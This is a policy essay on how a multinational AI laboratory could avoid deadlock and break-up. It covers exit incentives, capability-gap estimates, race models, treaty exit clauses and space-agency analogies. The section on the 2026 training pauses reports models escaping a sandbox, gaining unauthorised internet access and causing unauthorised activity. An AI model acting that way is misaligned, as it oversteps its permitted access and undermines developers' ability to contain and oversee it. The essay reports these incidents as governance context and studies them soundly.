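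Five of the seven governments are also backing bids for the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, citing Politico, lists Germany and Italy among the backers of the larger sites, and Finland, France and Poland among the backers of the smaller ones. Even a small site is supposed to have at least 25,000 AI chips, more than twice what the joint laboratory would get from all seven countries. The Commission expects to choose the winning bids by early 2027, and the winners will then have eighteen months to build.

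The national and industrial programmes are therefore larger than the joint one, at least on paper. If the laboratory became deadlocked, its members could continue their own programmes, which they never left. They would also lose little by leaving, because the processors that governments may lend to the laboratory belong to public computing centres, and a government that withdrew would get its computing time back.

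A government could reduce its support without withdrawing, by offering fewer hours the following year or time on older machines. Libnanews points out that the value of the 100 million hours depends on which machines the governments provide and on whether the laboratory can use enough processors together for its largest experiments. A government could therefore provide every hour it promised and still give the laboratory very little that it could use.

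The founders plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027 and to announce further contributors then. Before that, they have to choose a director, create both organisations and reserve the computing time.

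## How quickly leaving becomes attractive when the joint product is an AI model

If a joint laboratory releases the best AI model in the world and its members then fail to agree on the next training run, the laboratory will probably not keep its lead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines the results of many tests, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months.

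### Six and twelve months of standing still

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a laboratory that matched the best score and then stopped improving its model would be 7 points behind after six months.

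Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would overtake the joint model too. In May 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months, so the closed models had probably been improving faster than that. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer delays of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

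These estimates of the delay may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. After four to eight months of deadlock, the laboratory's model would probably be no better than one that anyone can download for free.

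This table assumes that everyone else keeps improving by 14 points a year. The last column uses Mistral Medium 3.5, which was 19 points below the best model when the French company released it in April 2026.

| Length of deadlock | Compared with the best model | Compared with the best open-weight model | Compared with a company as far behind as Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Level | 8 points ahead | 19 points ahead |
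| 6 months | 7 points behind | 1 point ahead | 12 points ahead |
| 12 months | 14 points behind | 6 points behind | 5 points ahead |

A deadlock that stopped chip purchases would also reduce the laboratory's share of the world's AI computing capacity. That capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that growth continued, a laboratory that bought no chips for a year would lose about 70% of its share, so members that then settled would resume work in a weaker position than when they stopped.

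### Members with and without their own AI companies

American companies would go on developing models whatever a joint laboratory did. A year of deadlock would do the United States little harm, so it could remain a member. But its alternative to the laboratory would improve by 14 points a year without any decision by the government. The United States would probably start quietly sending the laboratory less money and fewer engineers well before it gave notice.

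A member with no AI company, such as Luxembourg, would lose its only share in a leading model by leaving. After four to eight months, it could download an open model that was as good, or pay for a better one. That gives it a reason to stop paying for the laboratory, but it would become a customer rather than a competitor. In the worked example, a member left at month 7 because of a strong outside competitor. The example's numbers were invented, so their similarity to the real delay for open models is a coincidence.

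Being a customer has its own risks. Just before Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026), the American government used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. In December Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026). A government that expects more such restrictions may wait longer for a deadlocked laboratory, because it at least owns part of the laboratory.

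France would be in between. It has Mistral, but on these figures the joint laboratory's model would still be better than Mistral's after a year of deadlock. France could return to a national programme straight away, but it would have to accept a worse model for some time.

### Who has the computers

According to Epoch AI's chip import explorer, described in its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that even Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only a marginal role in AI clusters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, roughly what it has now.

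A computer's location does not determine who can use it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that companies rent out many of the systems in its database over the internet. A country may therefore have large data centres that mostly serve foreign customers, and a government without chips can rent some. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI developers do not use much of the world's AI compute. But renting at the scale of a frontier laboratory is expensive. Leicht cites the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic was paying for one of xAI's clusters.

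China shows that a country can get close to the frontier with a small share. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored about 5 points below the best model. The frontier had passed Kimi K3's score only in March. However, Chinese companies started with large engineering teams, which most middle-sized states would have to find.

### National plans in France, Germany and Japan

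France has the most ambitious plans of the three. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, according to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*. In December 2026 he said France had reserved 25 gigawatts of power for data-centre projects, compared with 0.9 gigawatts installed at the end of 2025. Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026) reproduces his statement. Reserved power is only a plan, and companies will decide what most of the data centres do.

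Germany's best-documented plan for 2026 is another joint AI project, which it coordinates. The project involves 19 EU states and covers everything from computing to applications. Eleven of them will pay state aid to their own companies and said they would start submitting their plans to the Commission in September, according to Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun*. Germany would therefore already have other partners if it left a joint laboratory.

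Japan buys American chips and cloud services and pays for Japanese-language models for its government. Chatham House, a British think tank, calls this hedging and says full independence is unrealistic for countries that hedge. It contrasts Japan with the United Arab Emirates, which has aligned itself with the United States in return for access to American models and investment in data centres.

Leicht estimates that a frontier laboratory outside the United States and China would need $500 billion over four years, about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, far more than any of these plans offers. At the end of 2025, France's data centres together had less than a fifth of that power. The European Future AI Initiative may get to use about 11,400 processors. Leicht concludes that no single middle-sized country could pay for such a project or withstand American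 pressure against it. These are one author's rough guesses, and he admits that some may be "off by a lot", but they would have to be about ten times too high before most European states could afford to go alone.

The EU also uses the figure of €500 billion, but as its minimum estimate of the investment Europe needs for the broader goal of technological sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. So far the Commission is raising about €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories.

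| Country | Main resource | Most likely course after leaving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Most of the compute and the best models | Builds alone, through companies that never stopped |
| China | Models about four months behind the best | Builds alone |
| France | Mistral and plans for large data centres | Builds a national model well behind the frontier, or looks for partners |
| Germany | Money, industry and European partners | Changes partners |
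| Japan | Japanese-language models and several foreign suppliers | Changes partners |
| United Arab Emirates | Money, energy and access to American models | Relies on the United States |

The last column is a judgement about what each country could do, and a new government could choose differently. If the judgement is roughly right, only two or three of the possible members could respond to a deadlock with a serious national programme.

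### What a member can take home

A country that left ITER would leave behind the reactor in southern France. The country's engineers would still know how it worked, but they would need billions of euros and many years to build another.

A trained AI model is much easier to take home. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on one portable disk. A member with a copy and enough chips could run the joint model at home within days. The laboratory could refuse to hand out copies, or encrypt the weights as MacAskill suggests, but either would weaken its promise that every member will have the model.

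Engineers take home what they have learned about training. Leicht describes hiring from a leading AI company as "somewhat legal industrial espionage", because the new staff bring its methods with them. A government with engineers on secondment to a joint laboratory would not have to hire them. Many would have a good reason to return. By Popa-Fabre and colleagues' count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. Leicht expects hiring to become a less useful way to acquire methods as companies keep their teams more separate.

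Computers are the hardest part of a joint laboratory for a departing member to take with it, so it matters which country they are in. A member that left the European initiative would stop lending its machines. If all the chips were in one country, the host would keep them and every other member would have to start again. ITER has the same imbalance, but an incomplete reactor is of little use to a host that has driven its partners away, whereas a host with a working data centre could start training its own model the same week.

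Losing access to the joint model also matters less as a deadlock continues. A model that was among the best in the world in the first month would, after a year, be worse than one anyone could download for free. A member therefore loses less by leaving later, although the worked example held this loss constant. The member would still lose money, damage relations and leave chips in another country.

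### Time to a comparable model

Suppose the laboratory's last model is the best in the world when the deadlock begins, and a member leaves twelve months into the deadlock. The member's own company starts 19 points behind, as Mistral was in April 2026, and improves by just over 7 points a year, Mistral's rate from Medium 3 in May 2025 to Medium 3.5. When the member leaves, its company is still about 12 points behind the laboratory's old model.

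| What the member does | Time from leaving to a model as good as the laboratory's last one |
| --- | --- |
| Runs a copy of the weights on its own chips | Days or weeks |
| Downloads an open-weight model | None, since better ones already exist |
| Improves its company's models by 14 points a year, with the returning engineers' help | About 10 months |
| Improves them at the old rate | About 19 months |
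| Has to build a data centre first | Up to 18 months more, the time allowed for the EU's gigafactories |

These figures assume that each point is as hard to gain as the last, and that returning engineers could double a company's rate of progress, which is optimistic. The target is also low, because by the time the member leaves, the best model is about 26 points ahead of its company's model, and the company will never catch up if it only improves as fast as the frontier.

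New companies have caught up, but it took them longer. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and two years later its Grok 4 scored within a point of the best model. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in early 2025, released its first large models about 17 months later. The better one scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eleven months old. Both companies were American and had easy access to investors, chips and experienced engineers. Leicht expects a well-funded international project to reach the frontier in about two years, and to produce a first model a few months behind the frontier much sooner.

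A government that leaves to run its own copy of the joint model or download another can have a replacement almost at once. One that leaves to build a frontier model should expect to spend at least two years on it, and probably more if it has to build the data centres first.

### How a departure could start a race

When two members leave with copies of the same model, each knows exactly how capable the other is on the first day and knows less every month after that. Satellite pictures and electricity contracts may show the size of a rival's data centre, but they reveal little about its training methods. After six months the rival may have gained nothing, or 7 points, or more if it found something new. A cautious defence ministry will plan for the larger gain, and its preparations will then alarm the rival.

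Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and M, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus s builds the AI first. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike each other winning.

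Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − L, which would be worth about s − L to it. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can only be sure of winning if letting it win is worth at least as much to the rival, that is, if

s ≤ L / e.

With a lead of 0.1 and maximum hostility (e = 1), the leader's safety can be at most 0.1, so the chance of disaster is at least 90%. With the same lead and e = 0.2, safety can rise to 0.5. At that level of hostility, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety.

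This result is worrying for a joint laboratory, because a break-up creates rivals that are almost equal. They have the same weights and have trained their engineers together, so L is close to zero and even mild hostility leaves little room for precautions. Britain and the United States were much safer in this respect in 1946, because the Americans were so far ahead.

The effect of secrecy is less obvious. Suppose neither team knows its own ability or its rival's. A little more safety helps a team in the half of cases in which it wins, but makes it lose slightly more often. These effects balance when

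s = M / (2 × e),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With M and e both at 1, each team chooses 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know everything, the average lead is one third, so safety is at most one third on average and the chance of disaster at least 67%. In this model, then, the race is more dangerous when the teams can see each other. Teams that cannot see their rivals expect an average one, while a government that always assumes the worst might cut its precautions much further.

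Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a different view of secrecy without using a mathematical model. In one of their scenarios, governments keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They argue that this can be stable only if governments can see what their rivals are doing. The two works differ because Armstrong's teams can respond to a close rival only by cutting safety, while Barnett and Scher's governments can also threaten the rival or negotiate. They think visibility is probably high at present because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. They list the time a country would need to reach a given level of AI capability as an open research question.

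The 2013 model also assumes that the winner of the race gets everything. AI development has not worked that way so far, since no model after GPT-4 has led for much more than three months and the second-best models have found plenty of users. The assumption would fit better if the leading model could speed up its owner's research so much that nobody else could catch up. Leicht thinks something like this may already be starting, because a company with better AI coding agents can use them to develop the next model. Whether or not this is true, governments will have a stronger reason to race if they come to believe it.

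### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in 2026, although it had several close competitors. In August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, the company paused training and moved resources to safety work, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with the internet blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

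Other developers kept releasing models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and had a newer model, GLM-5.3, by mid-October, which Epoch AI ranked first among open-weight models for cyber skills. European governments also wanted to move faster. In December, Macron told other leaders and companies at a meeting in Paris that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate.

At 14 points a year, eleven days of progress amount to about 0.4 points, much less than the margin of error on a leading model's score. OpenAI therefore risked very little by pausing, and its pauses are weak evidence that a company or government would stop for longer. A twelve-month deadlock would mean losing over thirty times as much progress.

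The pauses do show a gap in the 2013 model, in which nothing goes wrong until the race is over. OpenAI's agents caused trouble during development, and the company has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. An accident of this kind hurts the developer first, so a national programme might also slow down after one, even during a race.

OpenAI could decide for itself when to restart training. In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, and training was already running again. In a joint laboratory, a cautious member could have refused to restart until somebody had checked the fixes.

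## Rules that keep disagreement from breaking up the laboratory

After an accident, a joint laboratory needs a rule for switching its computers back on. If every member has to agree, the most cautious one decides, but if the director decides alone, that member may see no reason to stay. The founders face a similar choice with most rules for settling disputes. They can compare these rules using the stopping rule, under which a member waits another month as long as p × (J − N + K) is at least c. A rule can therefore help keep a member in the laboratory by making idle months cheaper (c), a settlement more likely (p), the joint project more valuable (J) or leaving more expensive (K).

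### Why buying time achieves little

This table changes one number at a time in the starting example.

| Change to the starting example | Member leaves at month | Disputes settled by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14 | 76% |
| An idle month costs 1 instead of 2 | 17 | 78% |
| The monthly chance of settling a soluble dispute is 40% instead of 20% | 8 | 79% |
| 10% of disputes have no solution instead of 20% | 18 | 88% |

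Halving the cost of an idle month gives members three more months to talk but leads to hardly any more settlements. In the example, members were already settling 76% of disputes before the change, and they can never settle more than 80% because the other 20% have no solution.

With faster talks, the member leaves six months sooner. If soluble disputes usually end quickly, eight months of failure is strong evidence that this one will not be settled. The members still settle slightly more disputes than before, and they waste less time on the hopeless ones. The big improvement comes from having fewer hopeless disputes.

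Delaying a departure is more useful where members are slow to agree. If the monthly chance of agreement is only 5%, halving c moves the departure from month 14 to month 41 and raises the share of settled disputes from 41% to 70%. But an AI laboratory is unlikely to have 41 months. If the frontier kept advancing by 14 points a year, the laboratory's model would by then be about 48 points behind, and an idle month would harm its members far more than it did at the start.

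### Confining the dispute

The statutes can reduce c, the damage a deadlock does, by treating each large training run as a separate decision. A failed vote on one run then would not affect salaries, smaller experiments or access to existing models.

In 1970 a quarrel about rockets led France to threaten the budget of a satellite organisation that was working well. The United Nations' *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975), which set up the organisation's successor, makes such a threat harder. Members must agree unanimously on five years of funding for the science programme and other basic activities, and they vote on the next five years towards the end of the third year. If that vote fails, they still have about two years of agreed funding left to keep negotiating.

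The European Future AI Initiative keeps its governments out of scientific disputes by letting the laboratory choose the projects. According to Libnanews, an advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will also help write the rules for dividing public computing time, which the governments might otherwise fight over.

Euratom's centre at Ispra drifted for years on provisional budgets, which shows the risk of relying on a carried-over budget alone. An AI laboratory in that position would also be protecting an ageing model, which a freely available one would probably match after four to eight months. It would be safer to let the carried-over budget expire after a fixed period, such as six months, and to have another rule for reaching a decision at that point.

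A dispute is harder to confine when it concerns the model that everyone is using, so the statutes need an interim rule for such cases. For example, the laboratory could keep the model running for uses that its testers have already cleared and block other uses until the members decide.

### Deadlines, defaults and outside deciders

Suppose the statutes end every dispute after six months by putting a default plan into effect. A member that waits out the six months loses at most 12 from the delay. It will therefore stay if the default is worth at least 12 more to it than leaving, however likely it thinks a settlement is. In the starting example, a full settlement is worth 60 more than leaving, so the default can be much worse for this member than a settlement and still keep it in the laboratory. The rule also ends disputes that the members would never have settled themselves.

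Members will find it hard to choose a default for when they miss the deadline, because any member that likes it can refuse to negotiate and wait. If the default is no run, the cautious members will wait, and if it is the full run, the others will. A default in between, such as a run twice the size of the last one with a stop for tests halfway, would give both sides a reason to look for a better deal. Intelsat used its deadline differently, lowering the vote needed for some decisions after 60 days. This helped if a proposal was a few votes short, but not if the United States opposed it.

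The decision could also go to a body outside the governments. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a project that the American government would run alone. Congress would give the board power to approve or refuse new training runs. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the next stage is safe. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe each time.

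In a joint laboratory, a board like this could replace votes that would otherwise split along national lines. But work stops at each checkpoint until the board approves, so a board that cannot decide causes the same deadlock as a divided council. The board would therefore need its own deadline and default decision.

The space agency sends disputes to three arbitrators. Each side picks one, those two pick a chairman, and nobody can appeal against the result. They rule only on how to interpret and apply the convention, so arbitrators with the same powers could not settle whether the laboratory should build a bigger model. They could be more useful if the laboratory's members had written a test into its statutes, such as a maximum rate at which a model may conceal errors. The arbitrators could then decide whether the model had passed.

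Governments do not like giving up control of such decisions, especially when they can guess who will lose, as Britain probably could in the dispute over the JET reactor. The founders of a laboratory should therefore agree on who will decide before they have anything to argue about. Even then, a member that loses badly may leave immediately, so a default or an outside decider will replace some long deadlocks with quick departures.

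### Optional programmes

Some disputes are insoluble only because every member has to take part. If one member needs a training run and another thinks it is too expensive, no budget will suit both. An optional programme can resolve this by letting the first member pay for the run with whoever else wants it.

At the space agency, a majority of all the members must accept a new programme. Members then have three months to opt out. Unless all the participants agree otherwise, they pay in proportion to national income, and none has to pay more than a quarter of the cost. A quarter would be a useful ceiling for an AI laboratory too, because the programme could then continue more easily if any one member left.

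Ariane is the best argument for optional programmes, but relying on them can draw resources away from the joint programme, as Euratom best illustrates. An AI laboratory could reduce this risk by requiring every member to pay for security, testing and the upkeep of existing models.

A country that opts out of a rocket has nothing more to do with it, but refusing to pay for a training run does not protect a country from a model it thinks is dangerous. Members who object to the cost of a run should therefore be able to opt out, while objections about safety should go to the technical board. Some governments will present an objection about cost as one about safety in order to stop the run, and the board will have to reject those objections.

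The members would also have to decide who gets the new model. Under the space convention, members that helped to pay for a programme can ask for its products for their own use. If an AI laboratory followed this strictly, some members would have better models than others, which would defeat the purpose for those that joined to avoid falling behind. If everyone got the weights free, nobody would want to pay. The laboratory could let members that did not contribute use the model for a fee, or give them the weights a few months later.

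### Side payments

Suppose a training run is worth 30 to each of four members but would leave the fifth 10 worse off, perhaps because the new data centre will be elsewhere. The four need the fifth's vote, and if they pay it 15, all five are better off than without the run. A side payment thus turns a dispute with no solution acceptable to every member into one with many, as the research programme in Japan did for ITER.

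The fifth member may work out that the run is worth 120 to the others combined and ask for 100. If this demand succeeds, other members will learn to object too. The ITER negotiators limited this problem by settling the terms for "the Host" and "the non-Host" before they named either. A laboratory's statutes could similarly guarantee a set share of the posts and contracts to the member that loses a vote on the site.

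The space agency spreads its contracts by formula. Each country's share of the contracts, weighted for technological interest, should ideally equal its share of the contributions. If a review, held every three years, finds that a country has received less than 80% of that ideal share, the director general has to propose a remedy. The members of an AI laboratory could share out computing hours and research posts in the same way. Under such a formula, a weaker company sometimes gets the work, but the members don't have to argue over each contract.

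If a government believes the run could cause a disaster, money will not satisfy it, but another concession might, such as reserving a fifth of the run's computing time for safety tests that the government helps to design.

### National programmes in the open

Plans like MAGIC would forbid national programmes. But a member that fears deadlock has good reason to keep one, and under a ban it would have to do so secretly. The alternative is to let members run national programmes if they declare them, keep them below a size limit and admit inspectors.

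This lets the member keep learning during a deadlock, so c falls. The size limit slows the growth of N. The other members also have less reason to assume the worst about its progress, which may be the most valuable effect, because that fear turns separate programmes into a race.

Members of the space agency must announce new civil space projects before defining them in detail, and offer other members a significant part of the work. They promise only their "best endeavours" to accommodate reasonable replies, which may explain why governments accepted the rule.

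Inspecting AI programmes is possible because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict system. Anyone who has chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. A joint laboratory could set a much higher limit, because it only needs to detect national training runs large enough to compete with its own.

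Britain's experience after the war is a reason for caution. After Britain told the Americans that it would build reactors, they became less willing to share plant designs. Inspectors may also learn commercial or military secrets, a risk that Scher and colleagues accept.

Developers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same amount of compute, so a fixed size limit allows more capable models every year. The members could vote to lower it, but a deadlocked council might not manage to. The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically each year unless the members voted to keep it. During a deadlock, however, this would restrict the national programmes just when the joint one had stopped, so members would lose more by waiting.

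### Notice, weights and staff

A notice period gives the other members time to find money, move their work or offer a compromise. In the starting example, however, it would keep few members from leaving, because there is only a 15% chance that the dispute has a solution when the member gives notice at month 14. Four months' notice would lead to a settlement in 9% of these cases, and twelve months' notice in 14%.

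Notice periods also add to the cost of leaving. Twelve idle months at 2 a month add 24, more than the original exit cost of 20. A member that foresees this may give notice in month 2 as a precaution and cancel it if the dispute ends well. The other members will then receive many notices that mean little.

The space agency's members cannot leave in the first six years. After that, their notice takes effect at the end of the following financial year, so the wait is between one and two years. A departing member must still pay its share of spending the agency has already committed, but it keeps the rights it acquired before leaving.

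Applied to AI, this last rule would let a member leave with the weights of every model the laboratory had finished. Withholding the weights would weaken the promise that made the member join. As a compromise, the laboratory could keep the weights on its own machines and release a copy six months after the member left. The member would still get what it had paid for, but at the recent pace of progress the model would by then be about 7 points further behind the best one, which would give the member less of a head start in a race.

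The statutes could also require seconded engineers to wait before working on a national frontier model. Inspectors might notice if a whole team moved to a national laboratory, but nobody could stop an engineer from giving advice. The British scientists who returned from the American atomic project needed years to work out what General Groves had kept from them, but they still had a large head start over people who had never worked on it.

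Rules for chips are easier to write than rules for knowledge. A country that leaves the space agency must compensate the agency for property lost on that country's territory, unless the two agree that the agency can keep using it. The agency's convention also protects its property from confiscation. A host country could ignore such rules and seize a data centre, but it would find it harder to present the seizure as an ordinary withdrawal.

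### Why high exit costs are a poor substitute

Raising the exit cost K from 20 to 60 kept the member in for only three more months, and it will deter some states from joining. With K at 20, a state that is thinking of joining should expect to leave in 24% of disputes and lose an average of 4.7 per dispute in exit costs. With K at 60, it would leave in 22% of disputes and lose an average of 13.1 per dispute.

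High exit costs also help whoever is blocking a decision. When a settlement is worth 60 more to a member than leaving, a partner that blocks it can demand concessions worth almost 60 before that member would rather leave. If the exit cost K rises to 60, the blocking partner can demand almost 100. The member stays, but on worse terms, and others see that blocking wins concessions.

Penalising a member for what it does after leaving is better than penalising it for leaving. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a former member would keep its AI trade unless it trained a frontier model without permission or took aggressive action, such as a cyber attack, against a member country. The draft has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty only if all the parties consent, they originally meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty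 implies a right to withdraw. A government that wanted to leave would probably claim that right anyway, adding a legal dispute to the original one.

### Committing one phase at a time

Participants in an optional space programme divide it into phases and state at the start how much money each of them will commit. A new phase needs the votes of two thirds of the participants, and those voting for it must together pay at least two thirds of the contributions. If the vote fails, those who want to continue can arrange to do so among themselves. A country that stops keeps its rights to the earlier results but must pay its share of the phase in progress.

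For an AI laboratory, a phase could be one training run, from reserving the chips to releasing the model. Members could leave with little penalty between runs, but K would be high during a run. Forethought similarly proposes selling shares in stages to finance one run after another. Some states might join for a single run even if they would refuse a ten-year commitment.

The fighter project shows the disadvantage, because the end of phase 1B gave France and Germany a convenient moment to stop. It was arguably better to stop then than with an aircraft half built. The space agency's rule would have let the willing members continue, though it would not have given Germany a company that could design a fighter alone.

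Members should vote on the next phase well before the current one ends, as the space agency does with its science budget. If they start arguing only after the last run has finished, the laboratory will be idle until they agree.

### Letting one member take the lead

The statutes could let one member manage a project when the members cannot agree on how to carry it out. After a set period of deadlock, any member willing to pay at least half the cost and all overruns could take charge of the blocked run. France accepted similar terms for Ariane, and the rocket flew. The rule makes it possible to resolve some otherwise hopeless disputes, and it may also raise J, because a single manager is usually faster than a committee.

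Letting one member take over if it pays most of the bill does not help when several members want to lead, as both sides did in the fighter project. It may even encourage a rich member to reject every compromise until the others give it control. The expense discourages this, unless the member values control enough to pay it.

A lead nation in AI could also shut the others out more easily than France could with Ariane, because it would be the first to have the finished model. The others would need guarantees that their engineers will take part in the run, that they will receive the weights on the day it ends, and that control will then return to the council. A lead nation should not be able to use the fallback to start a run that the safety board has refused.

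### Slowing down outside competitors

Outside competitors are the main reason idle months are so damaging. In the earlier calculation, a strong competitor halved the time before the member left. Limits on outside competitors could therefore do more to hold the laboratory together than most of its internal rules.

Members can impose such limits on companies in their own countries, for example by requiring a licence for large training runs, but they have much less power over foreign companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A laboratory of seven European states could not limit any of the leading companies.

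The laboratory could instead try to extend its lead. Forethought suggests that the joint project should pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it can go slowly at important moments. A laboratory with a lead of 14 points could pause for about a year before others caught up. But the members would first have to agree on a much larger budget.

If outsiders did stop, the members would be under little pressure to settle their disagreements. Those that joined for safety might be happy with that. The others would wait longer, but they would still give up eventually. A break-up would be especially dangerous if the limits on outsiders disappeared with the laboratory, so the limits should be in a separate treaty that continues to bind former members.

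### When an agreement to limit AI should end

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². GPT-4 took about twenty times the upper limit, so a joint laboratory could not train a frontier model while the treaty was in force. The halt might last for decades. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the rules can adapt quickly, but while the council has two members, a majority requires both to agree.

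Most such proposals include an end to the limits but do not explain in detail how the signatories would decide on it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in weapons and environmental treaties, but none of them sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

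| Treaty | Notice a state must give | What states have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Japan gave notice |
| New START | Three months | Russia suspended its participation without leaving |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months, or longer if the state is at war | Nobody has left |
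| Paris Agreement | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |

Finke compares several ways of deciding when to relax a limit on AI training. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could prepare for it and start huge training runs the next day. Governments could wait for a period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A council of experts might judge the danger better, although states may not accept its view.

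Technical tests are also hard to write. Finke describes a safety trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

Scher et al. and Finke both discuss a joint AI project as a possible condition for ending the limits. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would still have to obey them. A state that left a deadlocked laboratory could not then start a frontier run at home, which is a strong protection against a race. But if ending the limits required a particular state to take part in the project, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

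Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to approve them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This appears to make ending the agreement the default, so a government that wants the limits lifted has little reason to compromise. Finke also mentions letting a chosen group of signatories approve the conditions for everyone.

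A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which an outsider suddenly gets enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw altogether.

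Four months is a reasonable minimum wait before a member can leave a joint laboratory. The frontier moves about 5 points in that time, which would not ruin a member with a good reason to go. In a year it would move 14 points, and governments might refuse to sign an agreement that made them wait that long.

### One dispute under two sets of rules

Five members, A to E, own a laboratory. The director proposes a training run ten times the size of the last one. A, which pays the most and has its own AI company, wants the run, and so does B. C will support it only if C gets the new computers. D thinks the run is too expensive. E thinks nobody understands the current model well enough to build a larger one.

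Under the weak rules, four members have to agree, and a single vote covers the training run, the site and the year's budget. The treaty forbids national programmes, but nobody inspects for them. A member can leave with the weights after a month's notice.

Under the better rules, the run is an optional programme that needs the approval of two thirds of its participants. Any participant can send a safety objection to a technical board. If the dispute lasts more than six months, the laboratory starts a run twice the size of the last one and pauses it halfway for tests. Members must declare their national programmes and give four months' notice before leaving.

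| Month | Weak rules | Better rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Only A and B vote in favour. Hiring and chip orders stop | Only A and B vote in favour. All other work continues |
| 1 | C offers its vote in return for the site, but D and E still refuse | C accepts a testing centre and extra posts instead of the site |
| 2 | A secretly starts hiring for a national programme | D opts out. A declares a small national programme |
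| 3 | B hears rumours, and A denies them | Three of the four participants are in favour. E goes to the board |
| 4 | B recalls its best engineers | Inspectors confirm that A's programme is below the limit |
| 5 | D suggests a smaller run, which A no longer wants | The board asks for more tests |
| 6 | The members cancel their next meeting | The board is still divided, so the smaller run begins. E gives notice |
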